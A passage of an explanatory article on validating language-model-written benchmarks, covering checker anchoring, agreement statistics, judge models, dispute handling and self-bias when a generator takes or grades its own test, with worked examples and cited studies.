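FACTS Parametric, the part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* that tests what models know without searching, showed each question to three annotators, along with an answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proposed using web search. The annotators also received the address of a web page that might support the answer. They were instructed to judge the answer by what they could find on the web, not only by that page.

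Anchoring could do particular harm in this design because an earlier filter probably raised the share of wrong answer keys that the annotators received. The builders kept only the questions that five other models all got wrong, and "wrong" meant different from Gemini's answer. If Gemini's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was counted as wrong, so the question could stay in.

How much anchoring affected the results is unknown, because OKBench, YourBench, StreamMemBench and the FACTS tests did not randomly assign checkers to see or not see the answer key. A benchmark builder could measure the effect by planting errors, then showing the key to a random half of the checkers from the start and to the other half only after they have answered. Each group would need roughly 80 planted errors to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 80%.

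A result with a language model suggests that hiding the answer key from checkers matters. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write about 180,000 multiple-choice medical questions with answer keys, for use as training data. The model then answered the questions without seeing the keys. For 7.7% of the questions, none of its eight attempts matched the key, and in most of these cases all its recorded attempts chose the same other option.

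Such a disagreement marks an item as suspect without showing which answer is right. The model also failed to reach the human-written answer for 8.4% of older medical questions. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues dropped all these items, which removed many wrong keys but probably also some sound, difficult questions.

### What to ask the checkers

A human check measures only what the benchmark's builder asks the checkers to judge. In one of the larger human studies of model-written questions, Shashidhar and colleagues had 20 trained annotators rate 2,000 YourBench questions from 26 models. Each question received three ratings and counted as valid if the majority judgment was that it was clear, made sense, and could be answered from the source and from the cited passages. About 85% were valid.

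None of these criteria covers whether the answer key is true or whether somebody could answer the question without the source. The 85% is useful for comparing generators, but it is not an accuracy rate.

Asking for evidence makes a check harder to skip. *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports that annotators for FACTS Parametric had to supply a Wikipedia page that confirmed the answer. If they found none, the builders dropped the question. Annotators also had to reject an answer if reliable sources contradicted it or if the matter was disputed. For Maya's item, a checker would have to copy out the message about her diagnosis and name a source that lists the grains she must avoid, and would then see that rye is on the list.

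The evidence also has to cover later changes, such as a message from Maya that a second doctor has ruled out coeliac disease. Reading months of chat for every item takes a long time, so a builder can have the checker search the chat for words such as "coeliac", "gluten", "doctor" and "test" and read every message that turns up. This search may miss a change that Maya describes in other words, such as "I'm back on normal bread".

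FACTS Search, the part of the suite for models with a search tool, asked three raters about each item:

- Is the answer correct?
- Could a different answer also be correct?
- Is the answer likely to change in the next five years?

It helps to ask checkers directly whether any other answer is correct, because a checker who has confirmed one answer has little reason to look for another. In Maya's case, if the key were "rice salad", being asked this would lead a checker to consider corn tortillas.

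Rules like these still let some faults through. One published FACTS Parametric example is the query "cristian mijares record", with the answer key "59 wins, 9 losses, and 2 draws". The benchmark's rules require either a fact that does not change or a question that states the date. This query has no date, and the boxer's record would change with his next fight.

Checkers also have to be able to answer the questions. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) collected questions with several correct options from existing datasets, in fields such as law and biomedicine. People without expertise chose exactly the right set of options for 18% of the questions, and the best model did so for 42%. A benchmark builder who used such people for a blind check and treated each mismatch as an error in the answer key would throw out most of a sound benchmark. For this reason, the audit of MedCalc-Bench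 used physicians for its blind recomputation.

### When two checkers disagree

Liu and colleagues had two annotators independently review 210 items from StreamMemBench, their test of memory for recordings from wearable devices. The annotators judged whether the two requests in each item sounded natural, did not leak the evidence, depended on it and described different situations. The published pass rate of 90.7% combines all four requirements, so there is no separate figure for leakage. The annotators also had to know the evidence to judge whether a request depended on it, like the checker who already knows about Maya's illness.

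Their Cohen's kappa was 0.350. Kappa measures *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often independent checkers reach the same verdict, corrected for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.35 is low, which may seem odd when the pass rate was above 90%.

An example with 100 items shows how the two figures fit together:

| | Checker B passes | Checker B fails |
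|---|---|---|
| **Checker A passes** | 84 | 6 |
| **Checker A fails** | 6 | 4 |

The checkers agree on 84 + 4 = 88 items. But each passes 90% of the items, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. Both would pass an item 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the checkers achieved:

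kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

The checkers agree about most items because most items look fine to both. They agree much less about which items are faulty, which is what the builder wants to know. Of the 16 items that at least one checker failed, both failed only four. Checker B failed only 40% of the items that checker A failed.

StreamMemBench's result is close to this example. If 90.7% is the average of the two annotators' pass rates, they both passed about 85% of the items, both rejected about 4%, and disagreed on about 11%, or about 23 of the 210. At those rates, they would both reject about 300 of the benchmark's 7,760 pairs of requests and disagree on about another 850.

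The same verdicts can score much higher on one agreement statistic than on another. Shashidhar and colleagues report an agreement of 0.71 for YourBench, using Gwet's AC1. For two possible verdicts, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average pass rate. In the example with 100 items, this makes chance agreement 18%, compared with 82% under kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.88 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.85, while kappa is 0.33.

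YourBench's AC1 of 0.71 therefore does not show that its raters agreed twice as well as StreamMemBench's. If 85% of the individual YourBench ratings were positive, that AC1 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.15, and if 80% were positive, to about 0.38. A builder can avoid this confusion by publishing the table of verdicts, from which readers can calculate any statistic.

The table also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty items both checkers missed. Checker B found four of the ten faulty items that checker A found, so B seems to find about 40% of them. Since B found ten in total, there should be about 10 / 0.4 = 25 faulty items. The two checkers together found 16, which leaves about nine that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

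This estimate assumes that every rejection was justified, that the checkers worked independently and that all faults were equally easy to find. Mistaken rejections would make the estimate too high, while faults that are hard for every checker to see, such as a generic answer that suits any user, would make it too low.

Sometimes too few questions have more than one rater to give even a rough estimate of agreement. OKBench had two raters for each of 40 shared questions. At the clarity panel's overall rate, about six of those 80 ratings should be "ambiguous", but Li and colleagues report that no question received that verdict from both raters. Before checking thousands of items, a builder could have all the checkers rate the same 50, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the instructions.

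### Can judge models do the checking?

A language model is better suited to leakage checks than a person in one respect, because it can start every trial without remembering the last one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this when building MemJoin, a privacy benchmark of 288 invented cases, in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In each case, a reader can learn a sensitive fact only by combining several chat sessions. For example, one session gives the date of an appointment, another gives a booking code, and a third reveals that the code stands for a counselling programme.

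Three models served as validators, and they read the transcripts without being told the sensitive fact. Yang and colleagues kept a case only if it met three conditions:

- No validator could link the person to the sensitive service from any single session.
- At least two validators recovered the whole fact from the complete history.
- No validator recovered the whole fact after the builders had broken a reference that connected the sessions.

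A case with four sessions requires six separate readings. A person who had read the complete history could not then judge a single session fairly, so using people for this check would require many fresh readers for every case. The main weakness is that the same three models later graded the tested systems' answers. If all three fail to detect a connection, they may approve a case that leaks in a single session and also miss the disclosure in the answers.

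Models are less reliable at judging whether content is true. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had one clinician audit 60 items from an earlier version of their medical training data, and the clinician rejected ten. Two judge models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, assessed the same items:

| Fault | Found by the clinician | Gemini also found | Gemma also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 6 | 3 | 3 |
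| Unsafe recommendation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ambiguous question | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Invented information | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Based on the published kappas of 0.23 and 0.29 for factual errors, Gemini also flagged about nine items in which the clinician found no such error, and Gemma flagged about seven. Some of these may be real errors that the clinician missed, since nobody checked the clinician's work. With only six factual errors in the sample, each judge's true detection rate could be well above or below one half.

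The judges did better with a looser rule that flagged any item with a negative score on any of several clinical criteria. Gemini then flagged nine of the ten items that the clinician had rejected and 17 of the 50 that the clinician had accepted. Gemma flagged eight of the rejected items and 11 of the accepted ones. With Gemini as a filter, the clinician would have read 26 items instead of 60 and missed one bad item. The clinician still has to make the final decision, because about two thirds of Gemini's flags were false alarms.

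Using more judges helps less than their number suggests. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, used seven models with three prompts each, or 21 judges, to check labels for products in an online shop. Each label records whether a product's description supports a statement such as "the colour is silver". The judges often made the same mistakes, with an average correlation *r* of 0.36 between their errors. A common formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

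*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6

The 21 judges were therefore equivalent to fewer than three independent judges. Using different models improved accuracy more than using different prompts did. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

A majority of the judges agreed with the original label for 11,310 of the 12,726 products, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted these labels without human review. An expert then audited 400 of them and overturned 12, or 3%. All 12 came from the 300 cases where at least one judge had dissented. After adjusting for the mix of cases, the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the accepted labels, or about 270, were wrong.

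The expert overturned none of the 100 unanimous labels in the audit. By the same arithmetic as for OKBench, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. If the expert saw the judges' verdict before deciding, anchoring could also have made them miss some errors. The 3% does not apply to harder benchmarks, because checking whether a description mentions a colour is much easier than checking a medical score.

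Experts decided the correct label for the 1,416 products where the majority rejected the original one. The published counts imply that the original label was wrong in 946 cases and right in 470. Replacing every disputed label with the majority's choice would have corrected 786 errors and introduced 470 new ones. Judge models are good at finding items that need a person's attention, but their disagreement with a key isn't enough reason to change it.

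### The order of the checks

Checks that need an ignorant checker have to come before those that reveal the context or the key. Cheap automatic checks should come first so that people don't spend time on items that a program can reject. A sensible order is:

1. A program searches the query for the target fact and its aliases, and models take the closed-book trial.
2. People who have not seen the context try to answer the query.
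3. Different people read the context and answer the query without seeing the key.
4. These people then see the key, compare it with their own answer and copy out the evidence for it.
5. They look for other correct answers and for later changes in the context.
6. Someone new repeats the relevant checks on every item that a checker has rewritten.

OKBench used the same students for the guess and the blind answer, which saves money and works if they guess first. Separate groups are safer when many items share one context, because a checker who has read Maya's chat for one item can no longer guess the next without knowing what it says.

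| Failure | Check that catches it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The query states or hints at the target | People and models answer without the context | Facts that only later models will know |
| A generic answer passes | The builder grades the strangers' answers against the key | Generic answers that no stranger happened to give |
| The query is unclear or has no answer | A checker answers from the full context | Gaps that the checker fills with a guess |
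| The key is false | A checker answers before seeing the key | Mistakes that the checker shares with the generator |
| The context does not support the key | The checker copies out the evidence | Evidence that is real but irrelevant |
| Several answers are correct | The checker looks for another correct answer | Answers that nobody thought of |
| The key is out of date | The checker searches for later changes | Changes described in unexpected words |
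| The key reveals a private fact | The checker compares the key with a list of facts to withhold | Indirect clues |

A builder who can't do all of this for every item could run the automatic checks on the whole set, then have people check every flagged item and a random sample of at least 300 of the rest. The sample shows how much the automatic checks miss.

### What to do with disputed items

The rule for combining checkers' verdicts affects which faults remain. YourBench accepted a question if most of its ratings were positive. FACTS Search kept an item only if all three raters approved it, and Xu and colleagues also excluded questions on which their three annotators did not reach consensus.

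If three checkers work independently, and each notices 60% of the faulty items and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, a majority rule removes 65% of the faulty items and fewer than 1% of the sound ones. A stricter rule, which drops any item that at least one checker rejects, removes 94% of the faulty items and 14% of the sound ones. The strict rule is usually better for model-written benchmarks because a generator can replace the lost items for a fraction of a cent each. However, people disagree more about difficult items, so this rule may make the benchmark easier.

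If difficult items are scarce or valuable, the builder can examine the disputes instead. Each checker writes down an answer and the evidence for it, and an expert who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts answers the item too. The expert then reads the evidence from both sides. Depending on the cause of the dispute, the builder can do one of four things:

- If one checker made a mistake, keep the item.
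- If the key is wrong, correct it and have someone new check the correction, as FACTS Parametric did.
- If several answers are right, add them to the key or make the query more specific.
- If the experts still disagree, remove the item or move it to a separate set.

For example, one checker may approve the key "a meal without gluten" while another rejects it, citing Maya's later message about the second doctor. Reading that message is a better way to resolve the disagreement than a vote, which would only count opinions. If Maya wrote that the second doctor had ruled out coeliac disease, the key is wrong. If she wrote that the two doctors disagreed and she was waiting for another test, the chat does not show whether she has the disease. The builder should then remove the item or rewrite it to ask what she should eat until the result arrives.

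## Do model-written benchmarks rank models correctly?

Checking removes many faulty items, but some remain. Whether they matter depends on how people use the scores. A company that wants to know how often an assistant will overlook a customer's allergy needs accurate scores. Most readers of a benchmark, though, want to choose between models, so they only need the ranking to be right. If wrong answer keys lower every model's score by the same five points, the ranking stays the same. Faults can distort the ranking when they help some models more than others, and the model that wrote the test is the most likely to benefit.

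### Agreement with human-written benchmarks

The usual way to check a ranking is to take a benchmark that people wrote, have a language model write a new one on the same subjects, and see whether both put a group of models in the same order. Shashidhar and colleagues did this with YourBench for seven subjects from MMLU, the collection of exam questions. The source texts were a few Wikipedia pages per subject, and the new questions cost less than $15 in total. Eight models took both tests. The paper's column of averages contains arithmetic errors, so this table averages its subject scores afresh:

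| Model | Original MMLU | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1.00. The statistic here is Spearman's, which compares each model's place in the two rankings. If *d* is the difference between a model's two places and *n* is the number of models, then

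rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Two random orderings of eight models have a 1 in 40,320 chance of matching exactly, so the generated questions measure something that MMLU also measures.

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, ran a larger comparison. They took 12 datasets of human-written questions about texts, gave language models 100 texts from each, and asked them to write new questions. Thirteen models answered both the human-written and the model-written questions. When the researchers combined multiple-choice questions written by five language models, the rank correlation between results on the two sets was 0.91. The correlation between the scores themselves, compared for each model on each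 dataset, was 0.74.

These results depended heavily on which model generated the questions. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model, achieved a rank correlation of 0.92 on its own, slightly better than the mixture, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached only 0.25. GPT-4.1 mini put so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, and the correlation between scores fell to 0.28. For open-ended questions, where a judge model graded the answers, the mixture's rank correlation was only 0.61.

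Llama-4-Maverick had reworded most of the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the text, and had added wrong options. This could have favoured Llama-4-Maverick's own questions, but Majurski and Matuszek report that the results changed little when other models did the rewording.

In a further test, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write questions from textbooks in six subjects of MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU. Models' ranks on the new questions had a correlation of 0.83 with their ranks on the original, and their scores had a correlation of 0.78. They then read 120 of the new items and found 111 entirely correct. A benchmark in which about one item in 13 is faulty can still rank models roughly as a human-written one does.

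### What a high rank correlation hides

The models in the YourBench comparison range from Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, to Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger one from 2024. These two are 35 points apart on MMLU, and almost any test of knowledge would put Llama 2 7B last. The ranking of the models in between is much less certain. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B, in second and fourth place, are 5.8 points apart on MMLU but only about half a point apart on the generated version. Judging by the percentages, the astronomy part of the generated version had 71 questions, and three more correct answers there would have moved Qwen2.5 7B from fourth place to second.

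The statistic also gives no extra weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking, where most decisions are made. If the generated test had reversed the order of the three best of the eight models, the rank correlation would still have been 0.90. Similarly, Majurski and Matuszek's 0.91 over 13 models would result if the first and fifth models swapped places and two neighbouring models further down also swapped. Such a ranking would mislead someone choosing between the five best models.

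Shashidhar and colleagues also report a rank correlation of only 0.30 across all 56 combinations of model and subject, but their scores give rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.98 within each subject. The overall figure is low because the generated questions are much harder than MMLU's in some subjects but not in others. Qwen2.5 72B scored 91% on MMLU's social science questions and 52% on the generated ones, but in anatomy it scored slightly higher on the generated ones. The generated tests therefore rank models fairly well within a subject, but a score of 52% in social science and 83% in anatomy does not mean that the model knows more anatomy.

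A ceiling as low as 52% also suggests that many of the social science items are faulty, although they could just be hard. A correct ranking doesn't show whether the items are faulty or hard, because able models do better than weak ones even on a test with some random faults. Able models may also be better at exploiting leaks. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to guess from the answer options alone, it got 61% on YourBench's replica of MMLU. So a test can rank models correctly even when a good part of the score comes from clues in the options.

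### When the generator takes its own test

If the generator that gave Maya's item the wrong key, "a rye sandwich", later takes the test, it will probably propose rye bread again and pass, while a rival that proposes rice salad fails.

This is one form of *self-bias*, the advantage a model has on a benchmark that it generated itself. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured it for seven generators, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A raw score would not do, because one generator's test may be harder than another's. They therefore divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test:

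relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

If a model scores 60% on the human-written test and the reference models also average 60%, its relative score is 1. If it scores 66% on the test it wrote and the reference models average 60%, its relative score there is 1.1 and its self-bias is 0.1. Across the seven generators, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics, where the human-written test was MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, where it was MMLU-Pro.

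Contamination can also distort the human-written standard. If a model saw MATH in training, its relative score on MATH is too high, so the subtraction hides some of its self-bias and exaggerates the bias of models that did not see MATH. A statistical test showed signs of contamination in two of the seven generators for mathematics and four for language understanding, so the averages are more informative than the figure for any one model.

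### Where self-bias comes from

Yuan and colleagues looked for three causes and gave each its own experiment:

- To measure the effect of wrong keys, they kept the human-written questions but replaced the keys with the generator's answers.
- To measure the effect of style, they had the generator reword the human-written questions and kept the human keys.
- To measure the effect of subject choice, they used the generator's own questions, but with new wording and new keys from another source.

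The last experiment called for people to reword and answer thousands of questions, but OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Any mistake that o3-mini shares with a generator therefore makes the generator look strong in the subject being tested.

| Cause | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 0.092 | 67% | 0.054 | 80% |
| Subject choice | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
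| Style | 0.020 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |
| **Sum of the three** | 0.137 | | 0.068 | |
| **Self-bias measured directly** | 0.103 | | 0.058 | |

The shares are percentages of the sum of the three effects, which in mathematics is a third larger than the actual self-bias. The effects evidently overlap, so the split is approximate, but wrong answer keys are still by far the largest cause in both fields.

The paper also has a short proof that models tend to do better on their own keys. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives the answer *y* to some question. If model *i* writes the key and then answers the question again, the two answers agree with a probability equal to the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*)² over all answers. If model *j* writes the key, the probability is the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*) × *p*ⱼ(*y*). Averaged over all the models, self-written keys lead by

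(1 / 2*T*²) × the sum over all *i*, *j* and *y* of (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

where *T* is the number of models. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the lead is zero only if all the models answer alike.

For example, suppose model A answers "rice salad" 80% of the time and "rye sandwich" 20% of the time, while model B does so 30% and 70% of the time. A agrees with itself 68% of the time and B 58%, but they agree with each other only 38% of the time. The proof does not depend on which answer is right. It holds only on average, so a model that alternates between two answers can agree more often with a model that consistently gives one of them than with itself.

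### How ten wrong keys reverse a ranking

Suppose a generator writes 100 items and gets ten of the keys wrong. This is a realistic rate, since o3-mini judged about 12% of the keys in Yuan and colleagues' generated tests to be wrong. The generator and a better rival then take the test:

| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 90 sound items | 72 | 77 |
| Passes among the 10 items with a wrong key | 6 | 0 |
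| **Score** | **78** | **77** |

The generator beats its rival 78 to 77 because it repeats six of its own mistakes from the answer key. Correcting all ten wrong keys puts the rival back ahead, regardless of the models' other answers. The generator loses those six passes and can gain at most four from the other corrected items, so it ends with 76 or fewer. The rival keeps its 77 and may gain up to ten.

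The advantage equals the share of wrong keys multiplied by the difference in how often the two models match them. Here it is 10% × 60%, or six points, just enough to overcome the rival's five-point lead on the sound items. A rival with a 20-point lead would still have won. Self-bias of this size matters little when comparing Llama 2 7B with Qwen2.5 72B, but it can decide which of two leading models ranks higher. This is another reason why a high correlation over models that differ widely in ability is not reassuring.

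With only 100 items, a one-point lead could also be due to chance. Writing more items would reduce the role of chance but not the bias, because the share of wrong answer keys would stay the same. When Yuan and colleagues mixed questions from several generators in equal parts, the remaining self-bias was 0.021 with either 50 or 200 questions per topic.

### Writing the test and grading it

Some benchmarks have no answer key. In a translation benchmark, for instance, a judge model can grade each translation against the original. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found self-bias there too when they tested three of the leading models of mid-2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little online text: Bemba and Luo (spoken in Africa), Aymara (spoken in the Andes) and Kurdish. All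 three models translated all the texts into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations from 1 to 6.

The researchers turned the marks into places, with ties allowed, so a lower number is better:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

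On average over the four languages, each model came first on its own test. Only Gemini on Kurdish showed no self-bias.

To separate the effects of writing and grading, Xu and colleagues ran the experiment in two other ways. In one, the models wrote the texts but MetricX-QE, a program that estimates translation quality, did the grading. In the other, the texts came from a human-written collection and the models only graded. Self-bias here is the place a model gives itself minus the average place its two rivals give it, so a more negative number means more favour:

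| Model | Only writes the texts | Only grades | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.44 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.30 | −0.55 |

Grading had a larger effect than writing for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two effects compound. Doing both produced more bias than writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it produced less than grading alone. The graded texts differed between those two conditions, so the results are not strictly comparable. Bias was also measured relative to the other models' grades, not to human rankings of the translations, so a model may seem to favor itself partly because the other models grade it too low.

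One reason a model might find its own texts easier to translate is that the models wrote repetitive texts in languages they knew poorly. In 22% of Gemini's texts, some sequence of four words recurred at least ten times. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated a single word dozens of times. Gemini's translation skipped the repetition and ended with a sensible phrase about "various other activities". Gemini repaired its own broken texts somewhat more often than its rivals did when translating them. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's texts contained no such breakdowns and Claude still favoured itself most when it both wrote the texts and did the grading.

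Another reason is that a model may write easier questions when it must also write the answer key. In some runs, the models had to write a reference translation along with each text, and the texts became easier to translate, apparently because the models stayed with material they could handle. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the estimated error fell from 8.5 to 2.7.

Xu and colleagues found that self-bias was small, never stronger than −0.15, when the models wrote the texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. It was also small when the three models graded much weaker ones, and they agreed with each other. On Bemba, all three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third.

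Self-bias can still occur in English, however. When the researchers repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot prompts, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.21 in both English and Korean, close to its −0.22 in Bemba. Even a tiny bias can decide the ranking when models are nearly equal. On translation from Chinese, almost every score was close to the maximum, yet each model still came first on the test it wrote, with GPT-4.1 leading by 0.001 points out of 6.

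### Valid items that are too easy

Besides self-bias, which affects the generator's own rank, a model-written test can change the order of the other models because it may contain a different kind of question. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, studied this by having GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests that people had written carefully. CondaQA tests reasoning about what negated statements imply, and DROP tests counting, comparison and arithmetic with figures in a passage.

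The researchers first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that the original human writers had received. Of the questions it wrote, 63% were valid for DROP, meaning that they met the guidelines, but only 19% to 25% were valid for CondaQA. The researchers then wrote new prompts, reading 16 questions after each major revision. In the later versions, the model wrote eight questions per passage and was called again to reject unsuitable ones. Filtering out questions that repeated the negation raised the share of valid CondaQA questions from 69% to 81%. Adding examples of different kinds of reasoning raised the share for DROP from 44% to 75%, but a similar change for CondaQA lowered it from 81% to 38%.

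All 16 questions from the final DROP prompt were valid, but validity was 88.7% in a larger sample of 115. For CondaQA, it fell from 81% of 16 questions to 72.8% of 114. We should expect such drops. By the formula for clean samples in the previous section, 16 questions without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of up to 17%. Choosing the best of several prompts on so few questions also favours a prompt that did well by chance.

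Both tests also include *edits*, small changes to a passage or question that show whether a model has understood it. For example, an edit may change what a sentence negates, so that the same question has a different answer. Of the edits GPT-4 Turbo wrote, 89% of this type were valid, but only 65% were valid when it had to add a reasoning step to a DROP question.

Gill and colleagues then showed 16 language researchers unlabeled pairs of human-written and generated versions and asked which better met the guidelines. The researchers chose the generated version more often in most categories, though often narrowly. For edits that reword a negation, they chose it in ten comparisons and the human version in six, with 15 ties. The generated version led by 12 to 11 for edits that change what is negated and by 11 to 10 for CondaQA questions. The human version led by 11 to 6 for added reasoning steps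 in DROP. The preference for generated edits was clearer when a researcher and the team both judged the generated version valid. Gill and colleagues think the generated versions did well because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more strictly.

That simplicity was a disadvantage in the actual test. Five models took both versions, and most found the generated one easier:

| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
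|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA columns show accuracy, and the DROP columns show how much the words in the reply overlap with those in the answer key. Wrong keys written by the generator can't explain the difference, because people wrote the keys for the new questions. Three annotators answered each question, and Gill and colleagues kept only the questions on which at least two agreed.

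One pair of questions shows what may have made the new versions easier. The passage describes Sigma Octantis, a faint star more than one degree from the south celestial pole. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it on a cloudless night to find their direction to within one degree. To answer, a reader has to combine the star's faintness with its distance from the pole. GPT-4 Turbo's question is whether the star would be reliable for navigators under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas. A reader can answer no without the passage, since clouds hide every star.

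On DROP, the five models ranked in the same order on both versions. On CondaQA, the rank correlation between the two versions was −0.30, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

The samples are too small to support that conclusion on their own. The generated CondaQA accuracy comes from 59 questions, so each question changes it by 1.7 percentage points. The ranking on the human-written questions also changed in a second run, when the researchers asked about each passage in a separate chat instead of putting related passages in one chat. GPT-4o's accuracy on those questions rose from 69.8% to 76.3%, which moved it from last place to second.

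The difference in difficulty on DROP also needs to be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original questions in this comparison but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test, so the human-written sample was unusually hard. It scored 84.8 on the generated version, which was about as difficult as DROP as a whole. The study's most dependable finding is therefore that validity and difficulty are separate. A checker who approves an item because it follows the instructions has not tested whether it is hard enough to distinguish between good models.

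GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, did not rank higher on them. It fell from second to fourth on CondaQA and stayed third on DROP. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but it fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that wrong answer keys cause most self-bias, since GPT-4 Turbo did not write the answer keys here.

### Which remedies work?

Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for self-bias on their benchmarks. They had the generators combine their lists of topics, reword each other's questions ("cross-paraphrase") and reconsider each answer key after reading the other models' answers. They then mixed questions from several generators, first in equal parts and then with more weight on generators whose results agreed with the pool. The table shows the self-bias that remained. The starting values differ from those above because this experiment used more reference models.

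| Remedy | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Cross-paraphrase | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Reconsidered keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, several generators in equal parts | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, several generators with weights | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

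Mixing generators achieves most of the reduction in self-bias because each model has an advantage only on the items it wrote. If seven models write equal shares, each has its advantage on only a seventh of the test. With three generators in equal parts, the remaining self-bias in mathematics was 0.031, close to a third of the 0.100 that remained without mixing. In the example with 100 items, the generator's six-point advantage would shrink to about two points, and the better rival would win.

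But mixing generators does more to make the test fair among the generators than to make it fair to other models, which get no advantage on any part of it. Mixing also doesn't dilute a misunderstanding that the generators share, such as the one about rye. The weights could make this worse, because they reward agreement with the majority. They also add little with a small group. With three generators, the weighted mixture had a self-bias of 0.030, compared with 0.031 for equal parts.

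Reconsidering the keys helped less than expected given how much wrong keys matter, probably because it corrected so few. As judged by o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it fell slightly. The generator still made the final decision about its own key. Checks by people who answer the questions before seeing the key should help more.

Cross-paraphrase is the least convincing remedy. It reduced self-bias by about a tenth in mathematics and not at all on common-sense questions. Xu and colleagues warn that a model which rewords another's text may add its own style and so gain the advantage itself.

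For tests without answer keys, Xu and colleagues tried selecting the least repetitive quarter of the texts. When MetricX-QE did the grading, all three models showed less self-bias on these texts than on the most repetitive quarter. When the models graded their own tests, the selection made no clear difference for GPT-4.1. A benchmark builder who needs a judge model should therefore use one that isn't being ranked.

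The simplest remedy is to leave the generator out of the ranking as well. In Xu and colleagues' study, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and graded a test, and each test put a different model first. Comparing each pair only on the third model's test gives a consistent order of Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude. Gemini beats GPT-4.1 on Claude's test, Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's test, and GPT-4.1 beats Claude on Gemini's test. No model is then ranked using a test it wrote or graded, but two of the three differences are only about 0.05 places, so the order is not certain.

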